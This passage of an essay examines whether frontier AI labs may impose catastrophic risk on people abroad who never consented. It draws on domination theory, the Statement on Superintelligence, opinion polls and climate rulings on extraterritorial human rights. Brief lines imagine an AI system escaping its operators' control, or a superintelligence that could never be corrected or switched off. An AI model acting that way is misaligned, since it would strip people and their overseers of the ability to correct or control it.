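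Maheshwari and Nyholm explain this complaint with the idea of domination, which they take mainly from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In Pettit's sense, a person is dominated if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her choices, whether or not they use it. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The man is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. Similarly, a company that can expose people to danger whenever it wants, without having to justify itself or face any real penalty, has objectionable power over them even when they are not hurt.

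They identify three features of a dominating risk. The people who impose it have more power than the people who bear it (though two drunk drivers can also dominate each other), the bearers cannot get away without great hardship, and they have no control over how the power is used. The farmer's case has all three to an unusual degree. In another of their cases, office cleaners whose employers had not told them about an infection risk kept working because they feared losing their jobs. The cleaners could have escaped the danger by resigning, though with great hardship, whereas the farmer has nowhere to go.

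This account also explains why good regulation in the United States might still leave the farmer with a complaint. If Congress required a licence for every release, the company could no longer act at will. But the farmer would then depend on American officials whom she cannot vote out, and who could later relax the rules to please an industry or beat a rival. She would be safer but still dependent, like the man with the kind master. Compensation would not solve the problem either because, as Maheshwari and Nyholm argue, a payment leaves the recipient as dependent as before.

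### What power to contest would be enough

They suggest reducing domination by giving the people at risk a role in the decision that lets them challenge it, make proposals and hold the decision-makers to account. They leave open what the procedure would look like. For the Californian release, it would have to take place beforehand, because a later challenge could not undo an extinction.

One possibility is an international panel, independent of the developers and their home governments. The company would have to publish its estimate some months before a release, in enough detail for outsiders to check it. Anyone could object, including organisations of exiles, because a rule that let only governments object would exclude the Eritrean shopkeeper. The panel would have to give reasoned answers to serious objections, and could suspend the release until it had answered them. It would also need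 a way to punish a company that ignored it.

This arrangement avoids Hansson's dilemma by giving people a say that falls short of a veto. A single objector could force the company to defend its plans but could not stop it with a bad argument. Although she would not have consented to the risk, the company could no longer impose it on her as it pleased.

The right to contest a risk does not determine how large the risk may be. A fair panel could approve a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and a company under no control could release something harmless. Critics of Maheshwari and Nyholm raise a version of this problem when they point out that anyone who throws a frisbee in a park exposes strangers to a small risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such risks may involve a little domination, but that the benefits of letting people play outweigh it. They do not think the benefits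 of testing outweigh the complaint of the family in Chandler. The reply is sensible, but it requires a way to measure how serious a risk is, and the idea of domination does not provide one.

Pettit's theory also does not cover babies, because it concerns how adults should treat one another. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that endangering a small child may be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care. *Imposing Risks* also locates the wrong in the relationship between the people involved, and adds exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. A company that chose to test a dangerous system in Malawi because no regulator there could stop it would be exploiting Malawians. Similarly, Maheshwari and Nyholm report that companies moved tests of driverless cars from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules.

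The problem changes if the system is a superintelligence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) asks whether people could legitimately live under the authority of an AI far more capable than they are. People can contest a central bank's decisions because outside economists understand roughly what it is doing. Rost argues that if nobody could follow the AI's reasoning or tell when it was acting arbitrarily, even a benevolent system would dominate those it governed, and that existing political theory has no solution. On this view, a superintelligence that cured every disease could still leave everyone on earth unfree, including the company's engineers. People would have to use their power to object before anyone built it.

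### The demand for public consent

The best-known demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". Public support would therefore be necessary to lift the ban, but not sufficient.

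By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures, about one for every 60,000 people in the world. The signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Trade unions, religious groups and others included the same two conditions in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)*.

The Statement leaves open whose support counts, how anyone would measure it and how much would be enough. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it, describes the condition as "widespread public consent" in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. But "buy-in" could also mean favourable opinion polls in the countries that build AI, which would still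 give the farmer no say. The prohibition also might not cover the Californian system, since a model can be dangerous without outperforming all humans at nearly every task.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and runs the Future of Life Institute, makes the argument from consent most directly. Rost cites him among researchers who hold that building superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole is an impermissible imposition. Part of Aguirre's reasoning is that people would lose control even if the system did not kill them. *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (Scripps News, September 2026) reported his warning that unchecked development could lead to machines running civilisation. If that happened, every national government would lose control of its country, including governments that had opposed the project. On this argument,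 a company that builds such a system risks the independence of states as well as the lives of individuals.

Aguirre would allow people to go further with advanced AI after a real global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety. Until then, he wants governments to limit computing power. When world leaders at the UN called for a slower and better coordinated approach, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

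Aguirre's argument is strong against companies that intend to build something nobody could later switch off, because people have more reason to want a say in a decision they cannot reverse. It is weaker when applied to every risky model. If explicit consent from all humanity means consent from each person, Hansson's dilemma applies. If it means approval by some collective procedure, Aguirre needs to say which one, and why its decision would bind a person who voted against it.

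### Why a poll is not consent

Aguirre also claims to have some evidence of what people want. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He adds that his institute did ask, and that people find it unacceptable. The poll that the institute released with the Statement covered only the United States. In it, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent favoured robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development.

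Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5 per cent figure does not show that, because the other 95 per cent could include people who had no opinion or who wanted a race with some rules. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of opposition among Americans, but it is not evidence of what humanity thinks.

Opinion outside the United States may differ. The Ipsos survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covered 32 countries and found people more excited about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervous in Europe and North America. This counts against Truthdig's confident claim that the public would end the whole enterprise if it could vote, since Truthdig relies mostly on American surveys. It might even seem to help the company, because enthusiasm is high in many countries that build little frontier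 AI.

But people can be excited about AI without accepting a chance of extinction. A student in Jakarta may love a translation app without knowing that its makers see any such danger. Even if a survey question describes the risk exactly, answering it does not waive anyone's rights, because the respondents have no power to refuse the risk and the few thousand people in a sample have no authority over everyone else. Similarly, if 70 per cent of a hospital's patients said in a survey that they trusted its surgeons, the surgeons would still need each patient's consent before operating.

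Polls are still useful for checking claims about what people would accept, and governments could use them to decide where a public debate is most needed. A better survey would state the estimated danger and expected benefits, and ask people in Malawi as well as California.

### Who would decide under the proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outsiders could use that time to object, but only if the company had to tell them about the danger and someone had to consider their objections. Otherwise the decision would pass from the company to its own government.

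The same month, OpenAI's leaders suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The laboratories' consent matters because each of them endangers the others, but they cannot waive the claims of people outside the industry.

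Three proposals in the US Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If foreigners counted as third parties and could sue in an American court, the farmer could hold the company to account for lesser harms, but not for a catastrophe that left no working courts.

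Britain's plan would involve more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November. Disclosure would provide some of the information that valid consent requires. But Malawi and Eritrea are not G20 members and are represented there only through the African Union, which has one seat for its 55 member states. The farmer's government and the shopkeeper's rulers would therefore have only a small part in the negotiations, and the shopkeeper's rulers do not answer to him.

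### What a majority cannot give away

Even if 99 per cent of voters accepted the release in a fair and well-informed global referendum, more than 50 million adults could have voted against it. Even a majority that large cannot consent on their behalf, just as nine patients on a ward cannot consent to an operation on the tenth. If the majority may bind the minority, it must be because some decisions properly belong to everyone together.

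Majorities often make decisions about risk that bind the people who voted against them. Traffic kills roughly 40,000 Americans a year, about one in 8,500, and few people think that this violates the rights of everyone who voted for slower roads. So a one in ten thousand chance of death is not by itself too high for a majority to allow. But voters can lower the speed limit next year if too many people die, and almost everyone uses the roads or depends on people who do. Voters would have no such chance to correct their decision after an AI catastrophe, and many of the people endangered may not benefit from the technology.

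Other rights are not open to a vote. Most constitutional democracies forbid torture even if a majority wants a particular prisoner tortured. Some rights may even be beyond the power of their own holder to waive. John Stuart Mill thought that a man could not validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. If he was right, even a unanimous vote might not make it permissible to create a superintelligence that people could never afterwards correct or switch off. The objection does not extend to every risk of death, since people can validly consent to some, as climbers do when they hire guides.

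Unanimous consent among adults would also leave out more than two billion children. Parents may consent to a dangerous treatment that is good for their child, but not to a gamble with the child's life for their own profit. A mother in the farmer's village might reasonably accept the release for her newborn because it would improve the child's chance of surviving. A mother in California would find it harder to justify because her child would gain much less.

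Someone who believes in a floor can combine these points by letting people vote on risks only up to a limit. Below that limit, the world could vote on whether to release a system now or test it for another year, and the losing side would have to accept the result. No majority could impose a risk above the limit on anyone who refused. Unlike a veto for everybody, this rule would not let one frightened or greedy person block a project that stayed within the limit.

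Someone would still have to set the limit, which would give them a great deal of power. Constitutions address a similar problem by fixing basic rights before anyone knows which laws those rights will block. Governments could likewise agree on a maximum risk before any company applied to release a particular system, when it would be harder to adjust the figure to favour a particular applicant. The shopkeeper in Eritrea would have had no say in that agreement, but he would have less reason to complain about it than about the release, because the agreement's purpose would be to protect him.

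## When courts hold a state answerable to people beyond its borders

Even if governments agreed on a maximum risk, they would still have to decide who could complain when one of them exceeded it. Under human rights law, that depends on jurisdiction, the link that makes a state answerable for a particular person's rights. Courts and UN committees have recognised three kinds of link, and they disagree about whether controlling the source of a danger is enough. Most recent rulings concern climate change, because emissions from one country affect people in others.

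### Control over land, a person or a danger

A state is answerable to people in foreign territory that it controls. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, could not reach land she owned in northern Cyprus after Turkey's army occupied the area in 1974. The European Court of Human Rights held in the 1990s that Turkey was answerable to her because its troops controlled the area.

A state is also answerable to anyone its agents hold in custody, wherever that happens. In 1999 Turkish officers took custody of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan at Nairobi airport. Turkey controlled no part of Kenya, but the European Court held that Öcalan was within its jurisdiction from the moment Kenyan officials handed him over.

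On the causal model, a state is answerable to people abroad if it controls the source of a foreseeable harm to them. Suppose a government dredges a harbour, and the mud drifts across a border and kills the fish that a village there lives on. The government has no soldiers in the village and has never arrested anyone from it, but it must answer to the villagers for the loss of their food because it controls the dredgers.

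The idea behind the causal model is older than human rights treaties. *Extraterritoriality* (2025), a chapter on climate litigation, describes a dispute about Canadian smelters whose fumes drifted into the United States. An arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada owed that duty to the United States and not to the people exposed to the fumes, whereas the causal model would give those people their own claim.

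Before 2017, human rights tribunals generally required control over territory or over a person, according to ASIL's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights' Advisory Opinion on the Environment*. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a television station in Belgrade and killed 16 people. The European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a case against 17 NATO members because they had not controlled Belgrade. But when Turkish soldiers in Cyprus fired into a crowd and hit a woman outside the area Turkey controlled, the same court held Turkey answerable to her. Its reason, quoted in Cheng's *Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations and Causation in Climate Change Litigation*, was that the shooting was the "direct and immediate cause" of her injuries. The court later treated such cases as isolated acts at close range. A state can therefore be answerable for a shooting abroad but not for a bombing that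 does more damage.

### Two readings of one clause

Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to respect and ensure the rights of "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States takes the "and" literally and holds that the Covenant covers a person only if she is both in a state's territory and under its authority. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, negotiating for the United States, asked for the reference to territory, partly to keep the Covenant from covering people in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan.

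The Human Rights Committee, the UN expert group that monitors the Covenant, thinks the clause covers everyone in a state's territory and anyone elsewhere who is "within the power or effective control" of the state. One argument for this is that the Covenant protects a person's right to enter their own country, which would be nearly useless if only people already inside the country had it. Another comes from the Committee's 1981 decision about a Uruguayan trade unionist whom Uruguayan agents had kidnapped in Buenos Aires. The Committee found it unconscionable that a state might do to someone abroad what it may not do at home.

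The Committee's argument is stronger. The International Court of Justice also accepted in 2004 that the Covenant can apply outside a state's territory. In 2010 even the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, concluded in an internal memorandum that the literal reading was not the best one, although the government continued to rely on it.

Yet the Committee's reading does not by itself help the villagers who lost their fish. It protects a prisoner in a foreign jail because the state has power over the prisoner, but the dredging government has power over the mud rather than over the villagers.

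### The Inter-American Court's opinion of 2017

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most of Latin America. Colombia asked it for an advisory opinion because large construction projects in the Caribbean might damage the sea and harm people on its coasts and islands. Because the resulting opinion, OC-23/17, is advisory, it has no defendant and contains no orders.

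Colombia suggested that states should have human rights duties throughout the sea area covered by a regional environmental treaty. The Court rejected this, because a person does not come under a state's jurisdiction merely by being in a particular zone. But it accepted the causal model for environmental damage. When an activity in one state harms the rights of people in another, those people are within the first state's jurisdiction if it has effective control over the activity and there is a causal link between the activity and the harm. The damage must also be significant, which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious.

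Cheng complains that the Court did not explain why it made cause and effect part of the meaning of jurisdiction. The Court did reason that the state where an activity takes place is the one in a position to stop the harm. This is a good reason for giving that state a duty, but it doesn't settle whether the duty should belong to human rights law or to the older law between states. The Court also called jurisdiction over people abroad exceptional and told judges to interpret it restrictively, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that could cover everyone downwind of a factory.

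### What General Comment 36 adds

In October 2018 the Human Rights Committee took a similar step in General Comment 36, its official guidance on the right to life. The comment extends a state's duties to people outside any territory it controls if its activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" way. Under the comment, states must hold companies based in their territory to the same standard, which is why it matters for frontier AI. Courts often consult general comments, but these do not bind states, and the United States rejects this one's account of jurisdiction.

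The Committee applied the standard to a 2013 shipwreck. That October, a boat carrying more than 400 people began to sink in international waters, within Malta's search and rescue zone. People on board called the Italian coastguard, and an Italian navy ship was about an hour away, but Italy was slow to send it. More than 200 people drowned. The Committee decided that Italy had a special relationship with the people on the boat because it had taken their calls, had a ship close by and had duties under the law of the sea. It found that Italy had violated their right to life.

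The victims were easy to identify and Italy knew exactly what was about to happen to them, so the case does not show how the Committee would treat a more remote danger. A 2017 decision suggests it would be somewhat cautious. Palestinian villagers complained that Canada had failed to control two Quebec-registered companies that were building homes for Israeli settlers on the village's land. The Committee accepted that a state can have duties concerning what its companies do abroad, but found that the villagers had not shown a close enough link between Canada's duties, the companies' actions and the harm.

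The UN committee for economic and social rights, whose covenant contains no jurisdiction clause, has gone further. Cheng reports that in 2017 it recognised that a state has duties abroad wherever it can influence events there by controlling companies based in its territory.

### Sixteen children against five states

In September 2019, 16 children from 12 countries, including Greta Thunberg, complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. Two were Americans, who could not complain about the United States because it has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The children argued that the five states had violated their rights to life, health and culture by failing to cut emissions.

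The Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol to the Convention* (2021) deals with *Sacchi v. Argentina*, a complaint brought by children. Only one of them, Chiara Sacchi, was Argentine. Deborah Adegbile, who lived in Lagos, had been hospitalized repeatedly with asthma and caught malaria several times a year. Ranton Anjain had caught dengue in the Marshall Islands. Argentina replied that it had no power over children in other countries, and that nobody had linked anything it did to hot weather in France or a fire in Tunisia.

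The Committee adopted the Inter-American Court's test and added that the state must have been able to foresee the harm. It then reasoned as follows:

1. Argentina can regulate the activities that produce emissions on its territory, so it has effective control over them.
2. Those emissions contribute to climate change, which harms children inside and outside Argentina.
3. Argentina has known this for decades, and it signed the UN climate convention in 1992.
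4. The children had given enough evidence, for this early stage of a case, that they had personally suffered real and significant harm.

The Committee concluded that all the children were within Argentina's jurisdiction and that other countries' contributions to climate change did not excuse Argentina from responsibility for its own.

The complaint failed anyway, because the children had not first gone to the Argentine courts. They had argued that this would be slow and expensive, that a procedural rule might keep out claimants who lived abroad, and that no Argentine court could order the country to cooperate internationally. They also argued that people harmed by pollution from another country never chose any connection with that country, and so should not have to use its courts. The Committee answered that doubts about whether a remedy would work do not excuse people from trying it.

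Requiring claimants to try local courts first makes sense for someone who lives in the country, since its judges can often provide a remedy faster than a committee in Geneva. It is much harder on a girl in Lagos, who would need a lawyer in Buenos Aires, and in four other capitals to pursue all five states. The decision also leaves open whether a state is answerable to people abroad who face only a chance of future harm, which matters for dangers other than climate change. The Committee worded its test for cases in which harm "occurs", and these children had already been ill, so someone facing only a future risk would have to persuade it to extend the test.

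### The European rulings of April 2024

On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on three climate cases, two of which show how it treats people inside and outside a state's borders. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes older women to dangerous heat. The women lived in Switzerland, so its jurisdiction over them was not in doubt. The Court asked whether Switzerland had adopted adequate rules to reduce emissions and followed them. It found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life because it had not set a proper limit on its total emissions and had missed earlier targets. The association won, but the four women's individual complaints failed because they could not show that climate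 change affected them severely enough.

Switzerland produces only a tiny part of the world's emissions, and no Swiss policy could by itself prevent a heatwave in Zurich. The Court did not accept this as a defence. It held that a state can be responsible if reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. Otherwise, every state could avoid responsibility by pointing to the emissions of others.

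In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young people from Portugal brought a complaint against Portugal and 32 other European states. They described heatwaves that kept them indoors and disturbed their sleep, and forest fires that had frightened them. According to Cheng, one of their demands was that the European Union cut emissions by 68 per cent by 2030 instead of 55 per cent. The Court rejected the complaint against the other 32 states because they controlled neither Portugal nor the applicants, and it refused to treat control over emissions as a new basis for jurisdiction. The complaint against Portugal failed because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts.

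So a woman in Geneva can challenge Switzerland's emissions at the European Court of Human Rights through an association she belongs to, but a woman a few kilometres away in France cannot, even though the same heatwave affects them both.

### Whether the European Convention would become a climate treaty

The Court accepted that states control the emissions on their territory and that these emissions affect people elsewhere. It objected mainly that the applicants' rule would have no limit. Emissions mix in the atmosphere, so every European state contributes to heat and floods everywhere. If contributing were enough, Norway would be answerable to fishermen in Bangladesh and herders in Kenya, and no government could tell in advance to whom it owed duties. The Court said that this would turn the Convention into a global climate change treaty, which its members had not agreed to.

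A rule covering only people who live in the Convention's 46 member states would have avoided some of this. It would have let the Portuguese applicants bring complaints against Germany. But it would have been hard to defend, because someone in Morocco, across the water from Spain, is exposed to the same heat.

The best reply to the Court is that jurisdiction determines who may complain, while other rules determine what a state must do. After *KlimaSeniorinnen*, Germany already has to cut its emissions to protect people in Germany. If a Portuguese teenager could complain too, Germany would have to do much the same as before, since each tonne of carbon dioxide it doesn't emit protects people in both countries. Germany would not have to provide her with a school or a hospital. It would only have to take reasonable care over the danger it controls, and a court could dismiss her case if the harm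 was slight or unforeseeable. The Committee on the Rights of the Child applied such limits and has not become a global forum for climate complaints.

This reply is persuasive about the content of states' duties, although a government that counts people abroad may sometimes have to take more precautions. The reply is weaker about the Court's workload, because the Court already has tens of thousands of cases waiting and could not hear everyone on earth who suffers from the heat. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, however, the Court kept most of Switzerland's residents from bringing separate cases by admitting associations and setting a high bar for individuals, and it could have done the same for people abroad.

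The Court had a stronger argument when it said that its member states had not agreed to the wider rule. They signed a treaty that protects people "within their jurisdiction", and for decades judges had read those words more narrowly. That gives European judges a reason to hesitate, but it is a weak reason for other courts to do so, and a weaker one still for governments, which are free to agree on a new treaty.

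Part of the difficulty is also specific to climate change, which every state helps cause and which harms everyone. If only two or three states controlled a danger, a causal rule would make few states answerable, even if the danger threatened people everywhere.

### Two opinions in July 2025

The Inter-American Court returned to the subject after Chile and Colombia asked it what human rights require of states in the climate emergency. It received more than 260 written submissions and published its answer, OC-32/25, on 3 July 2025 (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, *After the Most Participative Process in Its History*, 2025).

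The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) keeps the causal test of 2017. According to its official summary, damage to the climate necessarily crosses the borders of any country that contributes to it. Together, these points seem to bring people abroad within the jurisdiction of any state whose emissions can be shown to harm them. This is close to the result the European Court rejected 15 months earlier.

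The Court required states to act with "enhanced due diligence", not to guarantee a stable climate. This diligence includes assessing the risks thoroughly, using the best available science, monitoring results, supervising companies and cooperating with other states.

The Court also held that the prohibition on massive and irreversible damage to the environment is *jus cogens*. States cannot make exceptions to such a rule, even by treaty; the bans on torture and genocide are the usual examples. The Court reasoned that people cannot exercise any right on a planet where they cannot live, so the law must protect the conditions for life at least as firmly as it protects the rights. This reasoning is attractive, and it could apply to other threats to human survival. But a rule becomes *jus cogens* only if states as a whole accept it, and the Court relied more on logic than on evidence of such acceptance.

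On 23 July the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states and advises UN bodies, gave its own opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that every state, whether or not it belongs to the climate treaties, must use the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state may breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies. It may then have to compensate an injured state that can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its loss.

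The Court also held that states must protect the climate in order to protect human rights. But it declined to decide when a state owes human rights duties to people outside its territory, leaving that to the terms of each treaty. Both sides of the dispute over the causal model can therefore cite the opinion. It gives a state like Malawi a clearer claim against a large emitter, but gives a farmer there no new claim of her own.

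### Developments in 2026

In May 2026 the General Assembly backed the International Court's opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran among those voting against. The vote shows broad support for a duty to prevent climate harm, but it did not settle the question about people abroad that the judges had left open.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may be the next to address this question. In May 2025, the Pan African Lawyers Union and dozens of other groups and lawyers asked it what African states must do about climate change. By November 2026 the court had received about 117 submissions but had not given its opinion, which is expected in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). One submission cites an estimate that the world's climate debt to sub-Saharan Africa will reach $45 trillion by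 2050.

The African Court has more freedom than the European one, because the African Charter contains no clause limiting it to people within a state's territory or jurisdiction. Cheng notes that the African Commission, the Charter's other supervisory body, once examined the effects of a trade embargo on people in Burundi without first asking whether the states imposing it had jurisdiction there. In *Anticipating a Climate Moment in Arusha* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marie Fall suggests that the Court should let people bring claims about climate harm from other countries, as Fall thinks OC-32/25 already allows.

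Even a bold opinion would interpret a charter that binds only African states. It might help a Malawian if a mine in Zambia poisoned her river, but it could not make the United States or China answerable to her. Melanie Murcott of the University of Cape Town expects such opinions to lay the groundwork for an African country to sue a rich one, and says such a suit is only a matter of time.

### Mayer's and Raible's doubts

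Some scholars think human rights treaties are unsuited to dangers of this kind. In *Climate Change Mitigation as an Obligation Under Human Rights Treaties?*, Mayer (2021) argues that these treaties require each state to protect people in its territory or under its jurisdiction, rather than to do what is best for the world. This distinction matters because cutting emissions is expensive at home and mostly benefits people elsewhere.

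Suppose a country produces 1 per cent of the world's emissions and spends 2 per cent of its national income on reducing them. Its residents pay the whole cost but get only a small share of the benefit, much of it decades later. If the government considered only their rights, it might save more lives by spending the money on hospitals or safer roads. Mayer concludes that the country must still cooperate with other states in good faith, to the extent that its own residents would be better protected if every state did the same. This duty is narrower than those the climate treaties already impose, and Mayer thinks that extending the human rights treaties further abroad cannot make up the difference.

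Later rulings have gone against parts of this argument. Six months after Mayer's article appeared, the Committee on the Rights of the Child extended jurisdiction in the way Mayer had rejected. *KlimaSeniorinnen* then found a substantial duty to cut emissions in a treaty that Mayer thought could support only a modest one. But *Duarte Agostinho* leaves people abroad protected only as a side effect of what a state owes its residents, as Mayer said they were.

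Mayer's example also depends on the fact that one country's cuts achieve little unless others cut too, which makes it unclear how much any one government must do. Many dangers do not have this problem. The dredging government, for instance, can end the harm to the village by itself, so it cannot object that it would be wasting its residents' money on a hopeless effort.

Raible (2023), in *Justifying Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations and Climate Change as a Counterexample*, considers why states have duties abroad at all. Raible's earlier book, *Human Rights Unbound*, explains jurisdiction as a form of political power over people. An army that runs checkpoints and prisons in a foreign city has such power, since it can give the inhabitants orders and punish those who disobey. A state whose emissions warm the atmosphere can destroy the livelihood of a farmer in Bangladesh, but it does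 not govern him in any ordinary sense. If political power is what justifies duties to people abroad, the argument that a state must answer to people in a city it occupies does not automatically extend to the farmer.

This is a fair warning against treating all foreign victims alike, and it resembles Besson's philosophical objection to the causal model. The reply to Besson also applies here, because a duty not to harm people need not depend on governing them.

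A third objection is that protecting foreigners would interfere with other countries' sovereignty. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court heard a climate case brought partly by people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. It agreed to consider their claims but rejected them, partly because Germany could not build flood defences in another country on its own authority. But Germany can cut emissions within its own territory, and no Bangladeshi government would regard that as an intrusion. Sovereignty limits what a state may do abroad to protect people, but it gives little reason to leave a danger at home unregulated.

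In *Addressing Climate Change through International Human Rights Law*, Bellinkx, Casalin and colleagues (2021) propose dropping the question of whose jurisdiction a victim is in. All states would instead share duties to cooperate on problems that concern humankind as a whole, and would divide the burden between them. This would suit harms with millions of causes, but O'Neill's objection to duties held by everybody applies, since a victim would have no particular government to complain about. There is no need to accept that drawback when a single state controls the danger.

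### Suing the company instead

A person abroad can avoid the dispute about jurisdiction by suing the company that endangers her. Civil liability, the law under which people must pay for damage they do to others, does not require her to be under any state's control, and the company owes its duty directly to her. In Europe she can generally sue a company where it has its headquarters, and a court there can enforce a judgment against its property.

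In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued RWE, a German energy company with no power stations in Peru. He lives below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts, and he feared that ice or rock would fall into it and flood the town. RWE had produced about 0.47 per cent of the world's industrial emissions, so he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting the town, roughly €17,000.

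In May 2025 a court in Hamm dismissed the claim but accepted most of the legal reasoning behind it. It agreed that a large emitter can in principle be liable for climate damage on another continent, and that neither distance nor government permission to run the power stations is a complete defence. If a danger is serious enough, the people it threatens can demand protective measures before any damage happens, and the emitter may have to pay its share of the cost.

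Lliuya lost because the danger to his own house was too small. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1 per cent, and thought the water would probably do little damage. Spread evenly, that is about one in 3,000 a year (0.01 ÷ 30). This is above the British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 a year, but that limit applies to risks to life, while the court in Hamm was considering damage to a building. A court might act on a smaller chance if people were likely to die. The case shows that a claimant can be right about causation and still lose because the harm is too unlikely.

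Civil courts also differ over whose interests they will consider. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to reduce its worldwide emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. *Extraterritoriality* notes that the court excluded the charity ActionAid from the case because the interests of the world's population were too varied for a single class action under Dutch law. An appeal court cancelled the 45 per cent target in 2024, though it agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions.

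In the United States, a judge may dismiss a foreign claimant's case if another country's courts would be more convenient. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, victims sued the American parent company in New York. The judge dismissed the case in 1986 in favor of India's courts, and the company settled there three years later for $470 million, far less than the victims had sought.

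A successful civil claim can give a person abroad money or an order against the company responsible, and no ruling on jurisdiction has yet provided either. A civil claim does less to change how a government regulates an industry, and it usually helps only people who can find a lawyer in the company's home country. The table compares the routes open to people abroad.

| Body | What links a state or company to a person abroad | Can she claim? |
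|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Control over territory or over the person, with a few exceptions such as shooting at close range | Not for harm from another state's emissions |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Control over an activity that causes significant harm to her rights | In principle, through the Inter-American Commission and against states that accept the Court |
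| Committee on the Rights of the Child | Control over the source of foreseeable and significant harm | Yes, if she is a child and has tried the responsible state's courts |
| Human Rights Committee | A direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on her right to life | Yes, against states that accept its complaints procedure, after trying their courts |
| International Court of Justice | A duty between states to prevent significant harm; reach of human rights duties left open | No, only her government can |
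| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | Climate opinion expected in 2027; the Charter has no jurisdiction clause | Not yet settled |
| German civil courts | Damage to her property, or a serious enough danger of it | Yes, against the company |

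## Whether the right to life already requires states to restrain frontier AI

The rulings on jurisdiction concern smoke, emissions and shipwrecks, and no international court has yet applied them to an AI system. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life already obliges governments to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is. If they are right, the farmer in Malawi could rely on existing law without a new AI treaty.

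### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

Their argument has six steps:

1. Every state must respect the right to life, either because it has joined a treaty such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights or because the right belongs to customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.
2. The right forbids governments to kill arbitrarily, and it also requires them to protect people from other threats to their lives.
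3. Under the precautionary principle, a government may not delay action against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain.
4. This is a general principle of international law, so it helps to determine what the right to life requires.
5. AI might cause human extinction, although nobody can say with confidence how likely this is.
6. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the danger.

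The second step, the duty to protect, has the most support from past cases. Without this duty, the right to life would not cover a system that a private company built. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to mudslides in Russia, and the Human Rights Committee applies it to disease, industrial accidents and road traffic. The duty should therefore apply whether people die because a terrorist misuses the Californian system or because the system escapes its operators' control.

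Courts have also said that a government must keep assessing the risks of a dangerous activity and must regulate its "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". If people die, the government must hold those at fault to account and compensate the victims. Druzin and colleagues add that developers who go ahead without being able to predict what their system will do should bear more responsibility for the results. But they leave open what the rules for AI should require, so a government could accept their whole argument, set up a licensing office and still license the Californian release.

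### Whether precaution is binding law

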